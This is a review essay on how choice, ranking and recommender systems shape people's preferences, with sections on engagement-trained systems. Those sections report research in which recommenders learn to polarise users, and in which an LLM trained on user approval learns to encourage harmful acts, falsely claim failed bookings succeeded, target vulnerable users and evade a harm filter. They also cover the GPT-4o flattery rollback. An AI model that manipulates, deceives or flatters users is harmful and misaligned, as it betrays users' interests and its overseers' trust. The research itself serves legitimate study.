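For half a century psychologists took a positive spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the studies' design can produce a positive spread even if nobody's preferences change.

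Suppose Hanna consistently values a toaster at 6 and a lamp at 5. Her ratings contain some error, and the first time she happens to rate both 5.5. When offered one as a gift, she takes the toaster because she prefers it. The next time, her ratings contain no error, and she gives the toaster 6 and the lamp 5. The toaster's rating has risen by 0.5 and the lamp's has fallen by 0.5, so the spread is 1, although she values both exactly as she did before. Her choice reflected a preference that her first ratings did not show. Brehm's method is especially prone to this problem because it uses pairs with similar ratings, and in some of those pairs an error will have hidden a real difference.

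A comparison group that receives a gift without choosing doesn't solve the problem, since the experimenter can't tell which item those people would have picked. Chen and Risen instead had some participants rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. They then sorted the items by the later choice and still found a positive spread, even though the ratings had changed before anyone chose.

Researchers can use that group to correct for the problem, by measuring the spread when the choice comes between the two ratings and subtracting the spread when it comes after both. Chen and Risen's objection to the older evidence was correct, but Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled 43 studies with designs that avoid the problem and still found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

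Another solution is to prevent existing preferences from guiding the choice. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed by too quickly to read. The flashes were actually meaningless characters. Participants later rated the destination they believed they had chosen more highly, but their ratings didn't rise when a computer had chosen for them.

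Sharot and a different group of colleagues then tested how long this change lasts. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), people rated holiday destinations before choosing between them, immediately afterwards, and two and a half to three years later. The change was still detectable then, and again only for choices people had made themselves. This is by far the longest follow-up for any of the three processes described so far. However, the holidays were hypothetical, so nobody found out what the one they chose was like. Hanna watches the clips she picks, and a few bad ones could easily outweigh any liking she gained from choosing them.

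### Defending a choice one never made

People can also come to like something because they wrongly believe that they chose it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. They noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the researchers call choice blindness. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face in front of them, such as liking the earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

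In later work, Johansson and colleagues (2014) had people choose between the same pairs a second time, and participants became more likely to pick the face they had originally turned down. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the method to political opinions by secretly reversing some of the participants' answers to questions and showing the answers back to them. In the first experiment, with 140 people, participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later their attitudes were still closer to the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who also had to argue for the reversed answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

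A week is a short time, but the influence was also slight, since people received only one false report of their own view. The larger effect among people who gave arguments suggests that they did much of the persuading themselves. A recommender that labels a row of videos "because you love stand-up" also gives its user a report about her own tastes, which may be wrong. The choice-blindness experiments did not test whether such labels change tastes in the same way.

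### Rules for a changing user

Curmei and colleagues turned effects like these into equations so that engineers could simulate users whose tastes respond to what they see. The user's preferences at step *t* are a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, as in Carroll and colleagues' model, and the recommended item's features are *v*ₜ. The user's rating *r*ₜ is *u*ₜ · *v*ₜ plus random error. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the user's preferences move.

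For mere exposure, the rule is

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + γ(*v*ₜ − *u*ₜ)

Each item moves Hanna's preferences a fraction γ of the way towards itself, whether or not she liked it. Suppose her value for comedy is 0.2, every clip scores 1 for comedy, and γ is 0.1. One clip raises her value to 0.28, and ten raise it to about 0.72. Ten items with no comedy would then lower it to about 0.25.

The second rule draws on operant conditioning, the tendency to repeat what brings good results and avoid what brings bad ones. Here the user reacts to surprise, *s*ₜ:

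*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + γ|*s*ₜ|(sgn(*s*ₜ)*v*ₜ − *u*ₜ)

*s*ₜ = arctan(*r*ₜ − *b*ₜ)

Her expectation *b*ₜ is a weighted average of her past ratings, in which a rating from τ steps ago has weight δ^τ. The number δ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes her expectations depend more on recent items. The arctan function compresses large surprises, |*s*ₜ| is the size of the surprise, and sgn(*s*ₜ) is +1 if it was good and −1 if it was bad. An item that beats her expectations draws her towards it, and a disappointing one pushes her towards its opposite. (The formula in the paper has *r*ₜ and *b*ₜ the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.)

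The third rule represents hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure or distress to fade back to a usual level:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + γ(*ū* − *u*ₜ)

The symbol *ū* stands for her fixed baseline preferences, to which she drifts back whatever the system recommends. The evidence behind this rule shows that people tire of an item, but not that their general tastes have a fixed baseline. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

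The choice of rule largely determines whether a simulated change will last. If Hanna stops using the app at 0.72, the mere-exposure rule keeps her there indefinitely, because only new items can move her. Under hedonic adaptation with a baseline of 0.2 and γ = 0.01, the value Curmei and colleagues use in their simulations, half of her gain disappears in about 69 steps. A simulation can therefore show what would happen if changes persisted, but it can't provide evidence that they do.

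The rules also predict different changes in preferences. In the mere-exposure simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew the user's preferences to a single item, while one that picked at random left them fluctuating around a neutral point. Under operant conditioning, preferences swung back and forth. The user grew keener on an item until her expectations caught up, and then one slight disappointment could make her start to grow bored with it. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings, and they did not test any of the rules on data from a working recommender.

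Other modellers start from different psychology. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike:

*u*ₜ₊₁ ∝ *u*ₜ + η(*u*ₜ · *v*ₜ)*v*ₜ

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∝ means the result is rescaled to length 1, so only the direction of her preferences matters. If a system keeps showing Hanna one item that she mildly dislikes, she comes to dislike it as much as possible under this rule, but to love it under the mere-exposure rule. Delplanque and colleagues' results for unpleasant smells fit neither prediction, since repetition left people's ratings unchanged.

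### Brands that people take with them

Experiments lasting an hour, or even a few weeks, can't show how years of exposure and choice affect a person. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied these effects using people who had moved between US states. They combined purchase records from about 38,000 households, covering 238 types of packaged goods, with a survey of where the members had lived. The leading brand of a product often differs from state to state. Someone who moves finds the same shelves, prices and advertisements as her new neighbours, so if she still buys differently from them, the cause probably predates her move.

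On average, 60% of the gap between the old state and the new one closed as soon as people moved. Half of the remaining 40% was still there more than 20 years later, and a statistically significant difference remained after 50 years. Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of the market in one state and 40% in another. A typical person who moves from the first to the second would buy it 48% of the time right after moving, and about 44% of the time two decades later.

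The immediate part of the change after a move shows how much of what looked like taste depended on the options and prices around the buyer. The slow part is some of the best evidence that past experience can affect choices for decades after the surroundings change, even when switching costs almost nothing. It doesn't show why, since familiarity, loyalty to past choices, beliefs about quality and habit could all keep someone buying her old coffee. The evidence on timing also comes mainly from comparing people who had moved at different times, rather than from following the same people for 50 years, and people who move may differ from those who stay.

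The migrants had also been exposed to their old brands for far longer than any experiment with a feed has lasted, many of them through childhood and much of their adult life. The longer they had lived in the old state before moving, the more closely their purchases still resembled those of people who had stayed.

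## How ranking and shortlists decide which options people consider

People who moved between US states immediately changed many of the brands they bought, presumably before their tastes had much time to change. A feed can also change choices immediately by altering which options a person notices.

### A model with fixed tastes

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who knows what she likes but doesn't notice everything on offer. She notices each option *x* with probability γ(*x*), and then picks her favourite among the options she has noticed. She therefore chooses *x* only if she notices it and misses everything she likes more:

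P(*x*) = γ(*x*) × ∏ (1 − γ(*y*)), multiplied over every option *y* that she prefers to *x*

Suppose Hanna prefers documentary A to sketch show B, and B to prank show C. The app places A far down the screen, so she notices it 20% of the time, while she notices B and C 80% of the time each. She watches B whenever she notices it and misses A, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If the app then moves A to the top and she notices it 90% of the time, her choices change completely:

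| Hanna's choice | A noticed 20% of the time | A noticed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary A | 20% | 90% |
| Sketch show B | 64% | 8% |
| Prank show C | 12.8% | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Hanna's tastes are the same in both columns. But economists often assume that people choose options in proportion to how much they value them. An analyst who applied this assumption to her records would conclude that she valued B about three times as much as A before the change, and A about eleven times as much as B afterwards.

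The model also allows odd patterns, such as a third show reversing which of the other two Hanna watches more often. If the app offered only A and C, she would watch A 20% of the time and C 64% of the time. Adding B leaves A at 20% but cuts C to 12.8%.

An analyst can still work out Hanna's tastes from how her choices change when the app removes an option, as Manzini and Mariotti show. In the first column, if the app removes B, Hanna still watches A 20% of the time, because she never passed over A for B. If it removes A instead, she watches B 80% of the time, up from 64%. One option can take choices away from another only if she prefers it, so she must prefer A to B, even though she watches B more than three times as often when both are available. The test gives the same result after the app moves A to the top.

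The analyst can also work out how often she notices A from how often she watches nothing. If she watches nothing on 16% of evenings when the app offers A and B, 16% when it offers A and C, and 4% when it offers B and C, the chance that she misses A is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, so she notices it 20% of the time.

These tests assume that a viewer's chance of noticing one show doesn't depend on which others are there. That is doubtful on a ranked screen, where removing the first item moves the second one up. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention can vary freely with the menu, the model fits any record of choices, which is the problem Dean raised about consideration models in general. To use the removal test on a real feed, researchers would have to keep every other item in place and leave a gap where the removed one was.

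### What a recommendation adds to discovery

People choosing a film often can't tell from the poster whether they would enjoy it. A recommendation could therefore affect their choice both by bringing a film to mind and by giving them evidence that they would like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these two effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them.

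For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets of 250, matched on predicted rating. The site's "top picks" came only from the first set and appeared on the home page with a predicted rating. A short survey showed the titles and posters of films from the first and second sets and asked users what rating they expected to give each film and how sure they were. Films in the second set appeared only in the survey, and films in the third set appeared in neither place.

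The main analysis covered 1,006 users over about six months. It compared films shown to users in the survey or among the top picks with their matched counterparts. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third set. Appearing in the survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and being in the recommended set raised it by another 1.8, to about 3.2%. On these figures, reminding people that a film exists does little to make them watch it.

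The split depends heavily on what counts as watching a film. The figures above include only films with some evidence that the person watched them during the study. When Aridor and colleagues counted every new rating, the survey added 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. The stricter measure seems more trustworthy, because the survey asked people to rate any listed film they had already seen and so probably prompted ratings of films they had watched long before.

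The survey was also a weaker form of exposure than the home page. A recommended film could stay among the top picks over several visits, and users could click on it, which they couldn't do in the survey. Some of the 1.8 points may therefore reflect stronger exposure rather than information about the film.

Visits to films' details pages are more direct evidence that information mattered. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while the survey left that chance unchanged. Effects on stated beliefs were much smaller. On average, a recommendation didn't make users surer of their expected rating or bring it closer to the site's prediction. It had these effects only on users who had been very unsure, and the estimates imply that even the least certain moved towards the prediction by just 0.05 stars or so. The comparison excludes users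 who had watched the film by the second survey, so it probably understates the effect.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the study, that information has a stronger influence than discovery, particularly for less experienced consumers. If so, much of a recommender's effect on choices comes from changing beliefs. The 2022 version also suggests how a brief recommendation could have a longer effect. Watching a film made users less unsure about similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. A recommendation may therefore have little lasting effect unless the user watches the film, because watching it can change what they expect from a whole genre.

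### Variety for one person and for everyone

Recommendations can change how varied each person's choices are and how much people's choices differ from one another, and the two can move in opposite directions. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each person's consumption becomes more varied, but the group consumes two items instead of four.

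In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, about 850,000 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For some, an algorithm chose the podcasts based on their music listening. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

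Personalised suggestions increased the number of podcast streams per user by 29%. To measure how varied each person's listening was, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is the share of someone's listening in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only comedy has an entropy of 0, and someone who divides her time equally between comedy and news has an entropy of 0.69. Among people who played any podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions, so each person's listening was less varied on average. Listeners also became less alike, as a measure of how far their mixes of categories differed from the average mix rose by 6%.

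The suggestions also affected listening that began elsewhere in the app, through search or a user's own library. Streams from those sections rose by 10%, and their entropy was 3% lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that someone who started a series from the home screen continued it from her library the next day.

The researchers followed the listeners for eleven weeks after the experiment. The effects shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, on the home screen and elsewhere. This is good evidence against a large lasting effect from a brief change in suggestions. But the treatment was very light, because the row vanished as soon as someone played or followed any podcast, and the comparison group also received suggestions. Years of personalised recommendations could have a different effect, partly through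 the accounts that a feed leads people to follow.

No one has run such an experiment over several years, so researchers have used simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. They varied the share of choices that simulated users made from a list of 20 recommendations, from none to all. Users made their other choices from a mix of popular items, past favourites and unfamiliar items. The researchers updated eight recommenders every month using these choices.

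At the end of the Last.fm simulation, users who relied more on recommendations listened to more varied music. On Amazon this effect was weaker, and heavier reliance generally concentrated purchases on fewer products. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items make up nearly all sales. With one algorithm, it rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. With the same algorithm, for example, raising the share of recommended choices from 20% to 80% increased coffee sales by 36% and reduced sales of an electrical outlet by 86%.

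Within each simulation, however, individual variety declined month after month at every level of reliance on the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback between users and recommenders gradually narrows what people consume. But variety also declined among simulated users who never took a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. The simulated users often returned to past favourites, which would concentrate their choices anyway. The formula for how much they valued an item depended on its popularity, its rarity and chance, with no term for personal liking. The simulations are therefore more informative about how demand can become concentrated than about whether anyone's tastes would narrow.

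### Shortlists from AI assistants

A page of search results may show dozens of kettles, while an AI assistant may name three. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, the shorter list raises the chance that a user notices each listed kettle to close to 1 and lowers it to close to 0 for every other kettle, unless she looks elsewhere. Suppose Hanna likes show A best, then B, then C, but an assistant offers her only B and C. If she reads the whole list, she will pick B every time, and an observer could not tell from her choice that she would have preferred A.

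An assistant usually gives reasons for its suggestions, so it can also change what a user believes about the options. The MovieLens results suggest that information about an option could matter more than the mention itself. But MovieLens users were familiar with the predictions of a non-commercial site, which didn't make arguments or answer their objections, so the effect may be a different size for assistants.

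Experimenters could separate the effect of listing a product from the effect of explaining the choice by randomly varying whether an assistant does each, then letting everyone choose from the full catalogue after a washout period. If people who had read an explanation still favoured the product more than those who had only seen it listed, the explanation had a lasting effect on their beliefs or tastes.

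Shopping agents that complete purchases themselves also make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. When Hanna asks an agent to buy a kettle, the purchase shows which kettle the agent ranked first, and she never compares it with another. A shop that records the kettle as her revealed preference may then recommend similar products to her.

### How producers respond to ranking

Ranking can change the choice set as well as the consideration set, because producers depend on being noticed. The work discussed so far treats the available options as fixed. Barlacchi and colleagues, for example, simulate shoppers and recommenders but not companies that stop making an unpopular product.

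Suppose the makers of documentary A can cover their costs only if viewers like Hanna watch it at least 25% of the time. Because she notices it only 20% of the time, they lose money, and eventually they close or start making sketch shows. Hanna now watches B 80% of the time. If the app later promotes documentaries, that can't bring back A, which she would have watched on 90% of evenings.

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) makes a similar argument about social media. People who post can see which messages spread, and they make more like them, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. Clementson argues that this could cause serious harm even if experiments find little short-term effect on individual users' beliefs. The argument is plausible, but the paper is a commentary and doesn't establish how large the effect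 is.

Producers need not all move towards the same popular format. Holtz and colleagues suggest that studios may do best with either many cheap niche programmes or a few expensive ones of broad appeal, depending on how varied people's listening is. Spotify's personalised suggestions made listeners less alike, which seems to favour niche programmes.

Platforms can also use ranking to support work that few people would otherwise see. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) describes a six-country experiment in which Pinterest showed a more balanced range of skin tones in its suggested content. Engagement with previously underrepresented content rose by 15%, and overall activity on the platform didn't change. Such an increase would give creators of this content more reason to keep making it.

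Whether losing an option matters depends partly on which options remain. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, argues that autonomy requires an adequate range of options rather than every possible one.

### When people ignore a new option

Adding an option to the choice set may do very little if nobody considers it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with nearly 1,500 university students in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. None of the students already had a tool for getting around the censorship, and Chen and Yang gave some of them free access to one for 18 months. The tool was fast and took less than a minute to set up.

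Chen and Yang found that almost half of the students given only access never used it. Almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites, even though they could now reach them easily.

Another group received the same tool along with four months of encouragement. These students got newsletters about blocked news sites for the first two months, then took four rounds of quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Their time on that site rose from almost none to an average of 5.6 minutes a week, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the study by the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

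The students kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended in March 2016, and the study continued until April 2017. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. The students didn't know which quiz was the last, so some might have kept reading in case there was another. Chen and Yang think this unlikely, because students could always look up the answers when a quiz arrived. Expecting another quiz also wouldn't explain why students paid for access after the experiment.

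Chen and Yang argue that the students had underestimated how valuable foreign news would be to them. After reading it, the students trusted the outlets more and were willing to pay more for access. Fear of the authorities is a less likely explanation for their earlier lack of interest, since the quiz payments were too small to overcome serious fear. On this account, the lasting change in demand came mostly from the students' new beliefs about the news sites, though habit may have contributed.

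Students also became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to plan on studying abroad. When Chen and Yang ranked students on all these outcomes together, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile.

The Spotify listeners returned to their usual habits within weeks, while many of the Beijing students kept reading for more than a year. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. One notable difference is that the Spotify experiment changed only which podcasts the app suggested to each group, while the Beijing students spent months learning about a kind of news they had rarely or never read, and could keep using it afterwards. The effects of a short period of attention may last longest when it leads people to try something they had wrongly dismissed and can still use once the encouragement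 stops.

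## Why a system trained to maximise engagement may learn to change its users

A feed could make Hanna like comedy more by showing her a lot of it, without anyone intending it. But operators train recommenders to increase engagement, so if Hanna would watch more once her tastes had changed, the training might reward the system for changing them.

### Russell's claim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this argument in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Social media algorithms typically aim to maximise clicks, and Russell says the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a sceptical blog post, quotes this passage. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the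 resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

An app gets more clicks when it can predict which item a user will click. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. Suppose an app can offer Hanna one video an evening, and she wants comedy on half her evenings and a documentary on the rest, in no pattern. The app will get a click about half the time. If she wanted comedy on nine evenings in ten, it could get a click on all nine by always offering comedy.

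The app could also get more clicks by predicting its users better, for instance by learning that Hanna wants comedy after late shifts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes this from changing the users so that they are easier to predict. A system can change its users by altering their interests or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

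Krueger and colleagues also define three terms that help in testing Russell's claim. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, revealed if training would teach the system that behaviour given enough data and capacity, and pursued if the system behaves that way. Russell's argument makes it plausible that an incentive to change users is often present. Whether training reveals it depends on how engineers train the system, and we need evidence from deployed systems to know whether they pursue it.

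### A short-sighted and a far-sighted choice

Suppose an app has two kinds of content. Content N has a 0.6 chance of pleasing a user each time she sees it. Content M starts with a 0.4 chance, but each showing adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9.

| Showings so far | Expected successes with N | Expected successes with M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

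A system that counts only the next showing picks N, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. One that adds up all ten showings picks M. Many far-sighted systems give later successes less weight than immediate ones, but M still has the higher total over ten showings if each showing's weight is more than about 73% of the previous one's.

In the example, M could be opera, which many people need to hear a few times before they enjoy it, or posts that make the user steadily angrier at her neighbours. The score is the same in both cases, so training on it won't lead a system to treat them differently.

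### How the training method matters

Many recommenders predict only immediate responses. X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, the company's own description of its feed, says that a neural network ranks posts and trains continuously on likes, reposts and replies. If each training example records only what a user did with one post, training gives M no credit for the later successes it makes possible, and so does not reveal the incentive to change users.

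Such a system can still change people by accident. If it happens to show M three times while trying things out, M's chance rises to 0.7, and if it keeps its predictions up to date, it will then favour M too. The system that Lankireddy and colleagues model also treats tastes as fixed, so it can't be optimising for a change in them, but it could still polarise users' preferences when it relied heavily on what already seemed to work and seldom tried anything else. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

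Reinforcement learning trains a system on the immediate and later rewards of its actions. If engineers use it to maximise engagement over many steps, a successful learner will show M. Companies do pursue long-run engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that optimising for immediate engagement alone could harm long-term value to users. Its method rewards recommendations for what users do soon afterwards, such as moving on from one pin to another, because data on long-term retention are sparse and arrive late. In live tests, the method increased engagement and retention.

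Designers can also reveal the incentive to change users by repeatedly keeping whichever version of a system gets the most engagement, even if they build no foresight into it. Krueger and colleagues studied an automated form of this selection, population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Its best immediate guess is zero for both, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary learners guessed zero, but adding the selection process could lead them to accept a worse score now for an easier task later.

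In a simulation of news recommendation, selection also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulated users, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. They tried rotating the learners between groups of users so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

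A company that compares two versions of its app selects between them in a similar way. If one version shows N and the other M, a test lasting two showings favours N, while a test lasting ten favours M. Neither version needs to look ahead, and the engineers may never learn why M won. However, a company makes far fewer selections than an automated process, and most of its successful changes probably don't work by altering users. A lasting rise in engagement can also come from what the algorithm learned, which is how Luo and colleagues explain the effect of the bedtime clips.

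### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse what can happen when a recommender uses reinforcement learning and its users' opinions can change. They draw the recommendation problem as a causal diagram. A recommendation affects what the user clicks, which is the intended route to reward. The recommendation may also affect her hidden interests, which then affect her later clicks.

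Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if that second route can raise the total reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The definition therefore requires both that the system changes the user and that this influence changes what the system learns to do.

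Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether it would exploit tampering. It offers 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises her chance of clicking articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

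With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the run inferring which side they were on. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did neither with centrists, whom opposing articles didn't polarise. The same pattern appeared with simulated users it had not been trained on.

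Showing the strongly left-wing user some right-wing articles first could increase total clicks. The system loses about 0.3 clicks for each right-wing article it shows her, so it would lose a little over two by showing seven or eight. If those articles raised her chance of clicking left-wing articles from 0.4 to the maximum, the system would then gain about five clicks from showing her 15 left-wing articles.

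A much cruder system earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the run, then recommended only the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that engagement doesn't require tampering, even though their learner repeatedly learned to tamper. But random recommendations include some opposing articles, so the cruder system probably polarised its users a little too.

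The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a manipulative strategy without being told to look for one. But the algorithm had only three sources to choose from, and the simulation included a rule that made the strategy effective. A real recommender would have to find such a strategy among millions of items, and its users' opinions may shift only weakly or in the opposite direction.

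### Measuring the shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues, one of whom is Russell, propose a way to check a recommender for such effects before a company releases it.

The method begins with logs of the slates an existing recommender showed and the items people picked. A neural network uses each person's history to estimate her preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule that links them to choices:

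P(*x*) ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × e^(β *u* · *x*)

As before, *u* · *x* is the item's value to the user. A higher β means she more consistently picks the item she values most. Training adjusts the network until its estimated preferences, put through this rule, make the logged choices likely.

The researchers then use the model to forecast how Hanna's preferences would develop under a new recommender. The network estimates her preferences, the new recommender produces a slate, and the rule simulates her choice. The researchers add that choice to her history and repeat the process many times.

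Next they compare the forecast with a baseline, either the preferences Hanna started with or those she would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. They value each item she chose in two ways, by her preferences at the time and by her baseline preferences, and add up the differences:

*D* = Σ (*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *u*ₜ^baseline · *x*ₜ)

If ten clips are each worth 0.9 to Hanna now but would each have been worth 0.5 under the baseline, the total shift is 4.

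Finally, they train a recommender that gets less reward when it causes large shifts in users' preferences. Its reward for each item is the sum of the item's value to the user under her current preferences, her starting preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. It gets the most reward for items she would value under all three.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. These are the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on those users:

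| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users gained nothing from what they picked, judged by their starting preferences. The short-sighted one moved users in the same direction, but not as far. Adding the penalty to the far-sighted recommender kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would accept it willingly.

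In practice, engineers would have only the learned model of users, so the researchers also used it to train and evaluate recommenders. The model still ranked the penalised far-sighted recommender above the unpenalised one, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalised one's score. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, the unpenalised recommender had an estimated score of 1.48 and a true score of −1.83, while the penalised one had an estimated score of 4.41 and a true score of 4.43. The model may therefore be least accurate about the systems that change people most.

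These results can't show how real people's preferences respond. The simulated users followed an economic theory in which people move towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose more consistently in certain regions of the preference space, so that moving them there would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that real settings may lack this property. With real people, researchers could check the forecast only against later choices, not against the preferences themselves. And if Hanna stopped noticing documentaries, the assumed choice rule could make it look as if she valued them less.

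Choosing a baseline also involves judging which influence is acceptable. For example, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can learn to influence people without looking far ahead if its training rewards their immediate approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. The same model also simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the chatbot's replies, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then repeated the process.

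Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded agreement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they did, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

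Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. This version scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Neither remedy tested was reliable. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead.

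Most of this training optimised only one or two turns ahead. Training with horizons of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't make the behaviour much worse, so the result is closer to next-click prediction than to the far-sighted system in Russell's argument. The experiment is good evidence about what the training rewards, but because the users were simulated, it is no evidence that anyone's preferences would change or that a change would last.

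A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The incident supports the idea that training on users' approval can make a chatbot flatter them, though OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to single out vulnerable users.

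### The case for a simpler explanation

The blog post that quotes Russell accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but doubts that recommenders already do. Its author expects any gain from making people more predictable to be too small to detect among random variation and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like. An app may also make someone more predictable by introducing her to a channel whose later videos she will reliably watch. That need only change which channels she knows about, not her preferences.

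If each showing raised M's chance by only 0.001 instead of 0.1, M would need about 400 showings to catch up with N. A large platform could still detect this effect by pooling data from its users, since about four million showings in each of two groups would usually be enough. But it would also have to keep showing M through a long period of losses, and then work out which earlier recommendations had produced the eventual gain. The difficulty of that last step is part of the reason the engineers who use early signals of retention turned to them.

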